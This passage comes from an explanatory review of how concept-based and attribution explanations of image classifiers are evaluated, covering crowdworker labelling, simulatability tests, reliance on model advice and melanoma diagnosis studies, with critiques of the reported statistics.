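In a trial that used ImageNet classes as the names and the dataset's own labels as the truth, workers' answers were wrong about 23% of the time. Some of these errors may be mistakes in ImageNet's labels. But workers took about 15 seconds for 15 images, which left little time to look up unfamiliar classes such as ground beetle.

Labelling errors greatly lower the correlation when the concept is rare. If a worker labelled the 10,000 images of the earlier example with a 23% error rate, they would mark 77 of the 100 parrots and 2,277 other images as parrots. The correlation for the perfect name "parrot" would fall from 1.00 to 0.13. Real workers probably make fewer mistakes on images that look nothing like a parrot, but even at a much lower error rate, most of the images they marked as parrots would be something else.

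Oikarinen and colleagues combined several workers' answers with Bayes' rule. Let π be the probability, before anyone answers, that the concept is present, and let η be the error rate. If k of m workers say yes, the new probability is

P = πA / (πA + (1 − π)B), with A = (1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ and B = ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ.

If two of three workers say yes, a majority vote would record the concept as present. With a worker error rate of η = 0.23 and a prior of π = 0.05, Bayes' rule gives only a 15% probability that it is present, because a rare concept needs stronger evidence. If SigLIP's guess of 50% for this image replaces the fixed 5% prior, the probability is 77%.

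This cut the number of answers needed per image to about a third. Together, the two techniques made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper than random sampling with majority votes. Testing a name cost $2.16, for 180 images with three workers each. The 40-fold figure comes from a simulation and depends on the assumed error rate. The estimated saving was about 150-fold in the 2025 version, which put worker error at 13%.

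SigLIP's probabilities strongly influence the combined labels. If SigLIP gives an image a probability of 1%, three workers who all say yes raise it only to 27%. The method also assumes that workers err independently, but an ambiguous name may mislead all of them in the same way. Letting the error rate vary between images gave slightly worse results.

### Which naming methods did best

The main study compared CLIP-Dissect and four other methods of describing neurons on 100 random neurons from each of two ImageNet classifiers. Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to find concepts that fit a neuron's entire activation range, though the study limited it to one concept per neuron. INVERT picks from the dataset's class labels. DnD uses language models to write a description from the images that activate the neuron most, and MAIA uses a language model that can also generate and edit images to test possible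 descriptions. The table gives the average correlations, first with the fixed 5% for every image and then with SigLIP's estimates.

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT-B/16, fixed | ViT-B/16, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
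| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations ranked first in every column. The two methods that rely on language models did no better than the simpler ones, even though they sometimes produced the best description of a neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these methods describe the top images too specifically (the "macaw" error) and that the quality of their descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron.

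The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain because it chooses its names with SigLIP, whose predictions also help to score them. With the fixed 5%, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is not significant on either model (p = 0.06 and 0.43), although it still beats the other three methods. Repeating the analysis with SigLIP 2 gave similar results, but that model is too closely related to SigLIP to be an independent check. A better check in the supplement used the names to find neurons that could recognise classes from other datasets. Linear Explanations again did best on all three datasets, though on one it led CLIP-Dissect by only 0.727 to 0.726.

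Using the fixed 5% also has a drawback, because 540 answers per name are few. In the trial with ImageNet classes, people had to give about 800 answers per name to match the accuracy of SigLIP alone. SigLIP mostly recognizes these classes well, so the result may not hold for more unusual names.

All the correlations are low, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to poor names, because worker errors also lower the scores and no single name can fit a polysemantic neuron. The study tested no SAE features. Oikarinen and colleagues expect methods based on language models to do better on them, since top images describe a monosemantic feature more completely.

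### Choices in an automatic naming pipeline

*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) studied how to get better feature names from a multimodal model. GPT-4.1 judged the names instead of human participants. It received a name and up to 200 new images, half of which activated the feature, and decided which images showed the named concept. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall and would be about 50% for random answers. The images were synthetic faces, tissue samples and satellite photographs, and the features came from models other than CLIP.

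Showing the naming model 24 example images instead of one raised the score on all three datasets, from 48.2% to 60.9% for faces, from 64.3% to 68.1% for tissue and from 63.4% to 69.7% for satellite photographs.

The best activation range differed between datasets. For faces, names were best when the examples came from the top fifth of activations. For tissue and satellite photographs, examples from a wider range gave 69.9% and 71.2%, compared with 63.6% and 65.0% for the most extreme images. One tissue feature detected reduced staining but may have responded most strongly to empty slides, which are pale but show no tissue. A person who rated names against those top images would then approve the name "empty slide", even though the feature detected reduced staining.

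Adding random images that don't activate the feature raised the score by 3.9 points for faces and 2.3 for satellite photographs. The 0.6-point gain for tissue was too small to distinguish from noise. Synthetic pairs of images that differ only in the concept scored higher than random images for faces, but lower for satellite photographs and tissue. A generator can remove a pair of glasses from a face, but it is unclear what a satellite photograph of open water should look like without the water.

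Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive images makes broad names look better than they are. In the parrot example, 100 random inactive images would include only about five birds, so the precision of "bird" would be 95% instead of 17%. Its F1 would be 98%, compared with 46% for "macaw", although "macaw" has the higher correlation over the full set. GPT-4.1 both wrote and judged the names, and people may understand the same words differently. Workers could label the same images to test whether they do.

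### Ambiguous words in a fixed dictionary

SpLiCE needs no naming step because its directions start out as words, but readers can still take a word in the wrong sense, as with "benefit" for face powder. An ordinary word such as "crane" could cause similar trouble because its single embedding may lie close to photographs of both the bird and the machine. Two-word phrases such as "construction crane" would help, but SpLiCE chooses phrases by how often they occur in captions, not by how clear they are.

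The labelling test might not reveal this problem. Workers asked to select every image with a crane might correctly mark both birds and machines, so the word would score well even though most readers of a concept list would picture only one. A more direct test would show participants the list without the photograph and ask them to choose between a picture of the bird and one of the machine.

Near-synonyms would cause the opposite problem. Workers would mark the seaside in many photographs where SpLiCE gives the weight to "beach" instead, so "seaside" would get low precision even though its meaning is clear. Researchers would therefore need to group words with similar meanings and add up their weights before applying the labelling test to SpLiCE.

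## Tests of whether explanations let people predict the model

A reader can know a concept's name without knowing how the concept affects the model's output. Simulatability tests measure whether people understand that effect. Participants study a model's predictions with explanations, then predict its answers for new inputs. In studies that first appeared between 2018 and 2022, explanations helped people when the model relied on something simple, such as snow in the background, but none of the methods tested helped them predict when a classifier would confuse two kinds of fox. Participants also accepted most of the wrong predictions they saw explained, and they had more trouble with longer explanations. These studies tested other models and other kinds of explanation, so their results only suggest what to expect of CLIP concept lists.

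### A training phase and a test phase

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) introduces a version of the test that works with any kind of explanation. In the training phase, participants see images with the model's prediction and an explanation of it. In the test phase, they see new images without explanations and say what the model will predict. A baseline group sees the same training images and predictions but no explanations, which shows how much people learn from the predictions alone.

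Participants completed three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images. They could look back at the training images during the test, so that the results would depend less on memory. Each participant took part in only one condition, because someone who had already practised without explanations would do better the second time even if the explanations didn't help. The researchers withheld the true labels because the task was to predict the model's answers, including its mistakes.

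Hiding the explanations during the test prevents them from giving away the answer, as SpLiCE's "retriever dog" would for the curly-coated retriever.

A second control group saw heatmaps that mark visually striking parts of the image and do not depend on the model. If people pay more attention when an image comes with an extra picture, this group should also beat the baseline.

The score, called Utility, is a ratio:

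Utility = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations,

with both accuracies averaged over the three rounds. If the baseline group predicts the model correctly 60% of the time and the explanation group 75%, Utility is 0.75/0.60 = 1.25. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

The Utility ratio depends on how hard the task is without explanations. If people predict the model with 80% accuracy without them, a 15-point gain gives a Utility of 1.19, and perfect predictions would give 1.25. Scores can therefore be compared within a task but not between tasks.

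### Heatmaps in three scenarios

Colin's team tested six attribution methods, which produce heatmaps of the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. They recruited 1,150 workers on Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed the quality checks, about 30 per condition in each of three scenarios.

In the first scenario, a classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background (snow or grass) instead of the animal. Half of the predictions shown were wrong, so a participant who just named the animal would match the model half the time. The baseline group matched it 61.6% of the time. Three methods did significantly better: Grad-CAM (82.5%, with a Utility of 1.34), Occlusion (74.9%) and SmoothGrad (74.0%). A heatmap gives nearly all the information needed here, because a person who sees the snow highlighted can guess the rule.

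The second scenario used leaves from two plant families that people can't separate by overall shape, so participants had to notice details such as veins and leaf edges. They scored 75.2% without explanations and significantly higher with SmoothGrad (85.0%), Saliency (84.8%) and Integrated Gradients (83.4%). Saliency had been one of the least useful methods for the huskies and wolves, so a ranking from one task may not hold for another.

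In the third scenario, participants had to predict when a standard ImageNet classifier would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. Again, half of the classifier's predictions were wrong. The baseline was 59.9%, and the six methods ranged from 53.7% to 60.0%, with no significant differences between conditions.

The data only weakly support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. They say the uninformative heatmaps made participants worse at predicting the model, but the Utility of these heatmaps was 0.95 for huskies and wolves, 1.02 for leaves and 0.94 for foxes. With about 30 people per group, differences this small could easily be chance. The control does show that an extra picture alone doesn't explain the gains in the first two scenarios.

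### Where the model looks and what it sees

The researchers considered whether the heatmaps failed with the foxes because they were unfaithful to the model, but scores on a standard faithfulness measure did not stand out for the fox task. Across the other two tasks, the more faithful methods were, if anything, slightly less useful. The researchers also considered whether the heatmaps were too complex, but those for foxes were no more complex than those for the other images.

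The third explanation fitted best. A heatmap shows which parts of an image affect the model's output, but not which features of those parts matter. When both classes have similar-looking ears, a highlighted ear doesn't reveal whether the model responds to its width, shape or colour. The researchers measured how similar the two classes' highlighted regions looked and found that heatmaps were less useful when the regions were more alike. However, the analysis covers only three pairs of classes, which also differ in other ways. The fox classifier's mistakes may not follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 examples, even with a good explanation.

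If the missing "what" is the problem, concept explanations should do better. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) tested this in the same three scenarios. CRAFT collects crops of the images that a classifier assigns to one class and factorises their activations into a few non-negative concepts. It measures each concept's importance by randomly weakening the concepts and recording how much of the variation in the model's output is due to each one. Participants saw each concept as a set of crops that contain it, and a heatmap of where it appeared in the training image. Other groups saw CRAFT's concepts without the heatmaps, or concepts from the older method ACE. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds.

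| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best attribution heatmap | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

CRAFT clearly helped with the huskies and wolves, where participants who saw its explanations predicted the model almost perfectly. On leaves, it beat the best heatmap by only 1.1 points. If each group again had about 30 people answering 21 test questions each, chance alone would often produce a gap of that size.

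With the foxes, all three concept explanations scored below the baseline. This counts against the idea that heatmaps failed only because they don't show what the model detects. Perhaps CRAFT found the wrong concepts, or the right ones were too subtle for participants to recognise in a new photograph. ACE's 47.0% is low enough to suggest that its concepts misled people, but the comparison is imperfect. The baseline and heatmap figures are identical to those in the earlier study, so Fel and colleagues apparently compared their new participants with people Colin's team had already tested. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the CRAFT results without replicating them.

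The concepts were reasonably coherent. In a separate test, participants looked for an intruder among five crops, which was hard because the intruder came from another concept of the same class. The 36 machine learning experts found it 70% of the time and the 37 laypeople 61%, compared with 20% by chance. When CRAFT split the concepts into narrower ones, accuracy rose to 75% for experts and 67% for laypeople, but only the laypeople's gain was significant. People can therefore see what a concept's images have in common and still be unable to predict what the model will do.

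### The protocol and CLIP concept lists

Neither team tested CLIP, and participants in the SpLiCE survey only rated lists. Of the methods tested with this protocol, CRAFT is the most similar to SpLiCE, because it also rewrites a model's representation as a non-negative sum of concepts. But CRAFT shows each concept as a set of image crops, whereas SpLiCE gives a word and a weight. CRAFT also finds a small set of concepts for each class, so participants see the same concepts again in different images. SpLiCE has a vocabulary of 15,000 entries, so a participant may learn that "snow" goes with "wolf" and then see "blizzard" or "winter landscape" in the next list.

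To run the protocol on SpLiCE, researchers would pick two classes that CLIP often confuses and show participants training images, each with CLIP's label and the concept list. Participants would then predict CLIP's label for new images shown without lists. One control group would see no lists during training, and another would see lists that belong to other images.

The researchers would have to decide whether participants should predict the labels from CLIP's original embeddings or from the rebuilt ones. A SpLiCE list describes the rebuilt embedding, and using rebuilt embeddings lowered ImageNet accuracy by 19 percentage points when Peirone and colleagues ran SpLiCE. The original and rebuilt embeddings must therefore have received different labels for at least 19% of the images. Participants who learned perfectly from the lists would still mispredict CLIP's original labels on many of these.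 Using the original labels is stricter, and it is the right choice if the lists are supposed to explain CLIP.

### Explanations of wrong predictions

The protocol scores people on how well they predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) instead tested whether an explanation helps people recognise a wrong prediction. It included 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each, 950 people in all.

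The researchers compared four kinds of explanation. Grad-CAM produces heatmaps for an existing classifier. BagNet classifies an image by adding up evidence from small regions, so its heatmap shows the actual calculation. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree classify an image by matching parts of it to patches from training images. Most participants couldn't have named the bird species in the main studies, and the researchers hid the class labels to keep people from relying on what they already knew.

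In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and decided whether the prediction was correct. The table shows how often they judged the prediction correct.

| Images and method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
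| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, participants accepted 60% of the wrong predictions. They could somewhat distinguish right predictions from wrong ones, most clearly with ProtoPNet, where the two acceptance rates were about 20 points apart. With BagNet on ImageNet, the gap was less than two points.

Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong. The study shows that these explanations do little to expose errors, but it does not show that they create trust, because no group judged predictions without explanations. The researchers argue that such a group would have had no basis for judging, since the labels were hidden. The group could indeed only have guessed which predictions were correct, but its acceptance rate would still have been informative, because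 people who know nothing about a prediction may assume that a computer is usually right and accept, say, 60% of predictions. Going by the reported standard deviations, acceptance of wrong predictions was also significantly above 50% in only three of the six rows (Grad-CAM and ProtoTree on birds, BagNet on ImageNet).

The distinction task avoids this problem because participants can't accept every prediction. They saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and tried to choose the correct one. Chance accuracy was 25%. When the model was right, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM on birds, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the model was wrong, accuracy fell to 26.4% with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

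For Grad-CAM and BagNet, participants also picked the class they thought the model had predicted. This tests a form of simulatability in which people see the explanations while they answer. When the model misclassified a bird, participants with Grad-CAM picked the model's prediction 53.6% of the time, but when asked for the correct class, they did only about as well as guessing. The heatmaps evidently helped them identify the model's prediction but not judge whether it was right.

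BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total, so the four heatmaps are enough to determine its prediction. Yet on birds, participants identified that prediction only 50.4% of the time when the prediction was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong. They apparently couldn't add up the red and blue shades by eye. This result is especially relevant to concept lists, which also leave readers to do a sum and make them guess how close each concept is to each class.

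People's guesses about a model's output will go wrong if their sense of similarity differs from the model's similarity scores. For ProtoTree, participants rated how well an image region matched a training patch, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's scores. CLIP's similarities between words may be closer to human judgment.

The two prototype methods may deserve better scores than they got. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for grouping the patches by class and hiding the activation values, which is not how many of these models work. It also calls detailed ratings of vague qualities unreliable. Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found them overwhelming. ProtoTree participants, for example, made only the last two decisions in a tree of up to ten steps. The published accuracies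 therefore describe simplified versions, which could be easier or harder to use than the originals.

Participants valued the explanations even though their scores on the task were modest. They said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one. They rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 after learning their scores.

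### How many concepts people can use

Each concept added to an explanation makes it more complete but gives the reader more to take in. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured this trade-off with 125 Mechanical Turk workers. Their explanations scored each type of scene by adding the weights of the concepts in the picture. In one example, "bedroom" gets 4.2 points for a bed and loses 1.5 for a coffee table and 1.3 for a sofa, so a picture with all three would score 1.4.

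Three groups of participants marked each concept on a checklist of 8, 16 or 32 as present or absent, while the computer added up the scores of four possible scenes. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each scene.

| Explanation | Participants | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
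| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | 25 | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

With longer lists, participants recognised a smaller share of the concepts in the picture. They also spent less time on each concept, 1.4 seconds in lists of 32 compared with 2.2 seconds in lists of 8. The drop between 8 and 32 concepts is probably real, but the difference between 16 and 32 could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

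However, participants' predictions of the model hardly changed with list length. The weights may explain this. Missing the bed lowers the score for "bedroom" by 4.2 points, while missing a flower, far down the same list, changes it by only 0.1. If participants mostly overlooked minor concepts, their mistakes would rarely have changed which scene scored highest.

The last column also only partly measures human understanding. For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues counted the scene with the highest score as the participant's prediction, so the computer did the arithmetic. They had selected images for which a perfectly completed checklist always gives the model's answer, so the roughly 36% of predictions that were wrong came from participants disagreeing with the dataset's labels about what was in the picture. People who had to add the weights in their heads might do worse, and list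 length might then matter more.

Finally, after learning how often explanations of each length matched the model, participants chose whether they would like to see 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. Of the participants, 28% chose 8, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64.

Bhalla and colleagues cite research for the claim that users best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts, and they recommend lists of about 10 to 30. Ramaswamy and colleagues likewise say their own study found an upper bound of 32. But nobody in that study completed a checklist with more than 32 concepts, so the results can't show that performance drops beyond that point, and recognition was already lower at 16 concepts than at 8. The results better support 32 as a limit on how many concepts people want, since 94% chose that many or fewer, although 73% chose 16 or fewer.

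The recognition results apply only partly to SpLiCE, because a SpLiCE list already names the concepts that the method found in the image, so the reader has to combine them but not search for them. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of task with 1,000 participants, who calculated a model's output for a given input or worked out how it would change if the input changed slightly. Accuracy fell as the number of operations increased. Together, the two studies are a reason to keep lists short, but neither supports a specific cut-off for SpLiCE.

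### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a much larger set of experiments, in which shorter explanations did help people predict a model. About 3,800 people in four experiments estimated apartment prices with help from a model that adds up weighted features. The researchers varied whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether participants saw the weights. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same eight facts about each one, and all versions of the model gave the same predictions for the ordinary apartments, so any difference between the groups must have come from how the researchers presented the model.

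The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of the four groups with a model and in a fifth group without one. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each new apartment. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights made clearly smaller errors than the other three groups. Those who saw all eight weights made the largest errors, larger than those of people who saw no weights. A second experiment with 750 people and lower apartment prices gave the same pattern. This suggests that a long concept list with its weights could leave readers worse at predicting the model than no explanation would, although adding up prices is a different task from interpreting words.

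The researchers also included a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment whose price the model badly overestimated because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who saw the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than participants who didn't. The number of features had no strong effect. So the people who understood the simple model best were no better at correcting its error, even though they could see the weight that caused it.

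Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights may have distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. Another possible cause they give is that participants had just guessed the model's prediction, and those who guessed it well started from a figure that was too high. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared.

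In the fourth experiment, 800 participants used the two-feature model without first guessing its prediction. Those who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the error, so the high starting figure can't fully explain this. Some participants saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

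## Experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions

In the apartment-price experiments, the people who predicted the model best were no better at correcting its mistake, so researchers have to measure decisions directly to learn whether an explanation improves them. On average, people decide better with a model's advice than without it, but adding an explanation to the advice has usually made little difference. The explanations most similar to concept lists were tested in studies where dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with the help of named visual features. In one study, the features increased the dermatologists' confidence and trust but did not significantly increase their accuracy. In a later study, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the design does not rule out other causes.

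### The standard design

Participants make the same kind of decision under three conditions: alone, with the model's answer, and with the answer and an explanation. Researchers either assign a different group to each condition or take the same people through all three. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the second and third conditions. Comparing the third with the first also includes the benefit of the answer itself, so the improvement usually looks larger.

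Another standard is the model's own accuracy on the same cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines human augmentation as HAI > H and synergy as HAI > max(H, AI), where H, AI and HAI are the performance of people alone, the model alone and the two together. If a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, a model 90%, and the doctor with the model 80%, there is augmentation without synergy, because the model helped the doctor but would have diagnosed more cases correctly alone.

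*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared eight earlier experiments, including the one on apartment prices, and found no synergy in any of them. In one on fake hotel reviews, people judged 51.1% of the reviews correctly on their own and 74.6% with the model's help. The model alone reached 87.0%, so participants would have done better by copying it every time. When a model is that much better than people, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by leading them to copy the model more often.

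### Right and wrong advice

Ideally, an explanation makes people accept the model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Let p be the share of cases in which the model is right, a the share of its right answers that people accept, and b the share of its wrong answers that they accept. On a question with two possible answers,

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b),

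because a person who rejects a wrong answer is left with the right one. Suppose that a model labels 100 photographs as "dog" or "wolf" and is right about 80 of them.

| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 68 of 80 (85%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Correct decisions | 68 + 12 = 80 | 72 + 8 = 80 |

Accuracy is 80% in both conditions, but people who see the explanation accept 50% more wrong answers. If a study reported only accuracy, the explanation would appear to have no effect, when it had made people more willing to accept the model's answers, right or wrong. This is easier to miss when the model is more accurate. If the model is right 95% of the time, a one-point rise in the acceptance of right answers cancels out a 19-point rise in the acceptance of wrong ones.

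Accuracy can also stay the same while errors become more harmful. If participants miss more melanomas but avoid an equal number of unnecessary biopsies, most people would consider the result worse.

Agreement with the model is a rough measure of reliance, since a participant may have reached the same answer independently. Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the model's separates reliance from independent agreement, and one of the apartment experiments did this. With more than two options, participants can also reject the model's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

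### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiments so that neither copying the model nor ignoring it would work well. They recruited 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers for three tasks. In two, workers judged whether each of 50 reviews, of beers or of books, was positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 practice questions for the Law School Admission Test. The researchers selected reviews so that the model was right on 84% of them, close to people's accuracy in pilot studies. The model was right on 65% of the law questions. For the reviews, workers earned an extra bonus only if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which they could not achieve by copying the model.

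Everyone who got the model's answer also saw its confidence, so the experiments tested whether an explanation adds anything to a confidence score, which most models can already supply. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. For the law questions, the researchers wrote a sentence or two supporting the answer, based on a preparation book. About 100 people completed each condition.

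On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, and people who saw the model's answer and confidence scored 89%, which was also better than the model alone. People who saw highlighted words as well scored 88%. Given the spread of individual scores, the true effect of the highlights probably lies between a loss of about 2.5 points and a gain of about half a point. This is stronger evidence than a non-significant result usually provides, because it rules out all but a very small benefit. Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit on the other two tasks either.

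On the beer reviews and the law questions, people who saw an explanation of the model's answer did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, as in the dog and wolf example. The model was right on 42 of the beer reviews and wrong on 8, so each point gained on the right answers offset about five points lost on the wrong ones.

On the book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily see most of these mistakes and learned to rely on the model less. They write in their abstract that explanations made people more likely to accept the model's advice whether or not it was correct, which fits the other two tasks better than this one.

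For the reviews, one of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases by hand, but people were no more accurate with these than with the automatic highlights. On the beer reviews, however, 70% found the model's help useful when it came with hand-picked phrases, compared with 57% when they saw only the answer and its confidence. These results are discouraging for concept lists because they suggest that clearer names and more fitting concepts could raise approval without improving decisions.

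One variant also highlighted evidence for the second most likely answer when the model was unsure. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, as the researchers had intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. After doubting the model's answer, they still had to find the right one themselves. For an ambiguous photograph, a concept list could similarly show which concepts favour "wolf" and which favour "dog".

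### Averages over many experiments

To see whether such results are typical, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They converted each result into Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. A g of 0.5 means one group's average was half a standard deviation higher than the other's.

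| | Comparisons | People with AI, against people alone | People with AI, against the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |
| Explanation | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |

Explanations made no significant difference to either measure, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give them less attention. The data do not quite justify that, because the table compares different experiments rather than conditions within the same experiment, and researchers may have added explanations to harder tasks. The table also pools explanations of every kind, so the average could hide the benefit of one useful kind. Still, if explanations in general helped a lot, some sign of it should appear in 142 comparisons.

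It mattered much more whether people or the model did better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the model alone when the model was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one paper that used the same interface and participant pool, and equally accurate models, for different tasks. On photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the model 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the model 73% and the two together 69%.

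They suggest this is because people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the model. That may partly explain why HIVE's participants, most of whom couldn't have named the bird species, accepted so many wrong predictions. So a concept list could help an ornithologist but mislead a beginner, even if both understood every word on it.

An analysis of newer studies seems to contradict the finding on explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, read and combine 420 papers on people working with generative AI, yielding 1,955 comparisons. The average gain over people alone was 0.53, and it was larger in studies where the AI explained itself (p = 0.002). The analysis did not correct for the number of characteristics tested, but this result would remain significant after a simple correction for up to 25 tests.

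A bigger problem is that studies with explanations may differ in other ways, such as using stronger models. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory and say it doesn't establish causes. Even if explanations did cause the gain, it might not extend to concept lists. A chatbot's explanation can supply facts that a person needs to solve the problem, while a concept list describes a photograph the person can already see. The list can still help people who don't know which details matter, which is the usual reason for giving doctors concept explanations.

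### Concept explanations for melanoma

Melanoma is a dangerous skin cancer that can look much like a nevus, or ordinary mole. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a review of AI for cancer diagnosis, found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Seventeen of them used image-based explanations such as heatmaps, and only eight used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

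Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that gives both kinds of explanation. They trained it on 3,611 images in which 14 dermatologists had marked characteristics such as "grey patterns" and "white lines". Like a concept bottleneck model, the system first detects these characteristics, then diagnoses melanoma if at least two of those it found indicate melanoma. It names the characteristics it found and outlines them on the image. The explanation therefore lists the inputs to the final decision, but doesn't show how the network detected them.

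The researchers tested the system with 116 clinicians in three phases. The clinicians first diagnosed images without the system, then with its diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. The table shows how often clinicians agreed with the system and gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on melanomas and on nevi.

| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
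|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Showing the diagnosis alone improved accuracy significantly. Adding the explanation raised accuracy by another 0.9 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Overall agreement with the system rose significantly. Agreement with wrong diagnoses did not rise significantly, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −1.2 to 10.9 points, so a considerable increase in overreliance remains possible.

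These figures fit the pattern in the dog and wolf example, on a smaller scale. If the system was wrong about 19% of the images, in line with its balanced accuracy of 81% on test images, the agreement rates imply that clinicians accepted about 80% of its correct diagnoses without explanations and 82% with them. That increase would add about 1.5 points to their accuracy, while their greater acceptance of wrong diagnoses would subtract about 0.9. The explanations would have made clinicians somewhat more willing to agree with the system in general, which would have slightly improved their accuracy because the system was usually right.

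Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%, both highly significant. But the average scores rose by only about 3.5% each, from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from about 6.7 to 7.0 for trust. The larger percentages probably come from averaging the relative change for each image, which gives more weight to increases than to decreases. If one score doubles from 4 to 8 and another halves from 8 to 4, the average score stays the same, but the average relative change is +25%.

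Higher trust is useful only if it depends on how reliable the system is. In the third phase, clinicians also saw how certain the system was, but they trusted its uncertain diagnoses as much as its confident ones (6.96 and 6.95). They trusted it slightly more when its characteristics matched those they had chosen in the first phase, but the correlation was only 0.09, so the match accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust.

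The clinicians' own choices also show how hard it is to say what a correct concept explanation would be. The researchers compared lists of characteristics with the Dice coefficient,

D = 2 × (shared items) / (items in the first list + items in the second list),

which gives 0.5 for two lists of two items with one in common. For pairs of clinicians looking at the same image, the average was 0.28. Between clinicians and the system it was 0.27. By this measure, the system's explanations were as close to a clinician's as another clinician's would be. In a rating survey, many clinicians would nevertheless have marked them down for not matching their own.

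### Eye tracking and a second look

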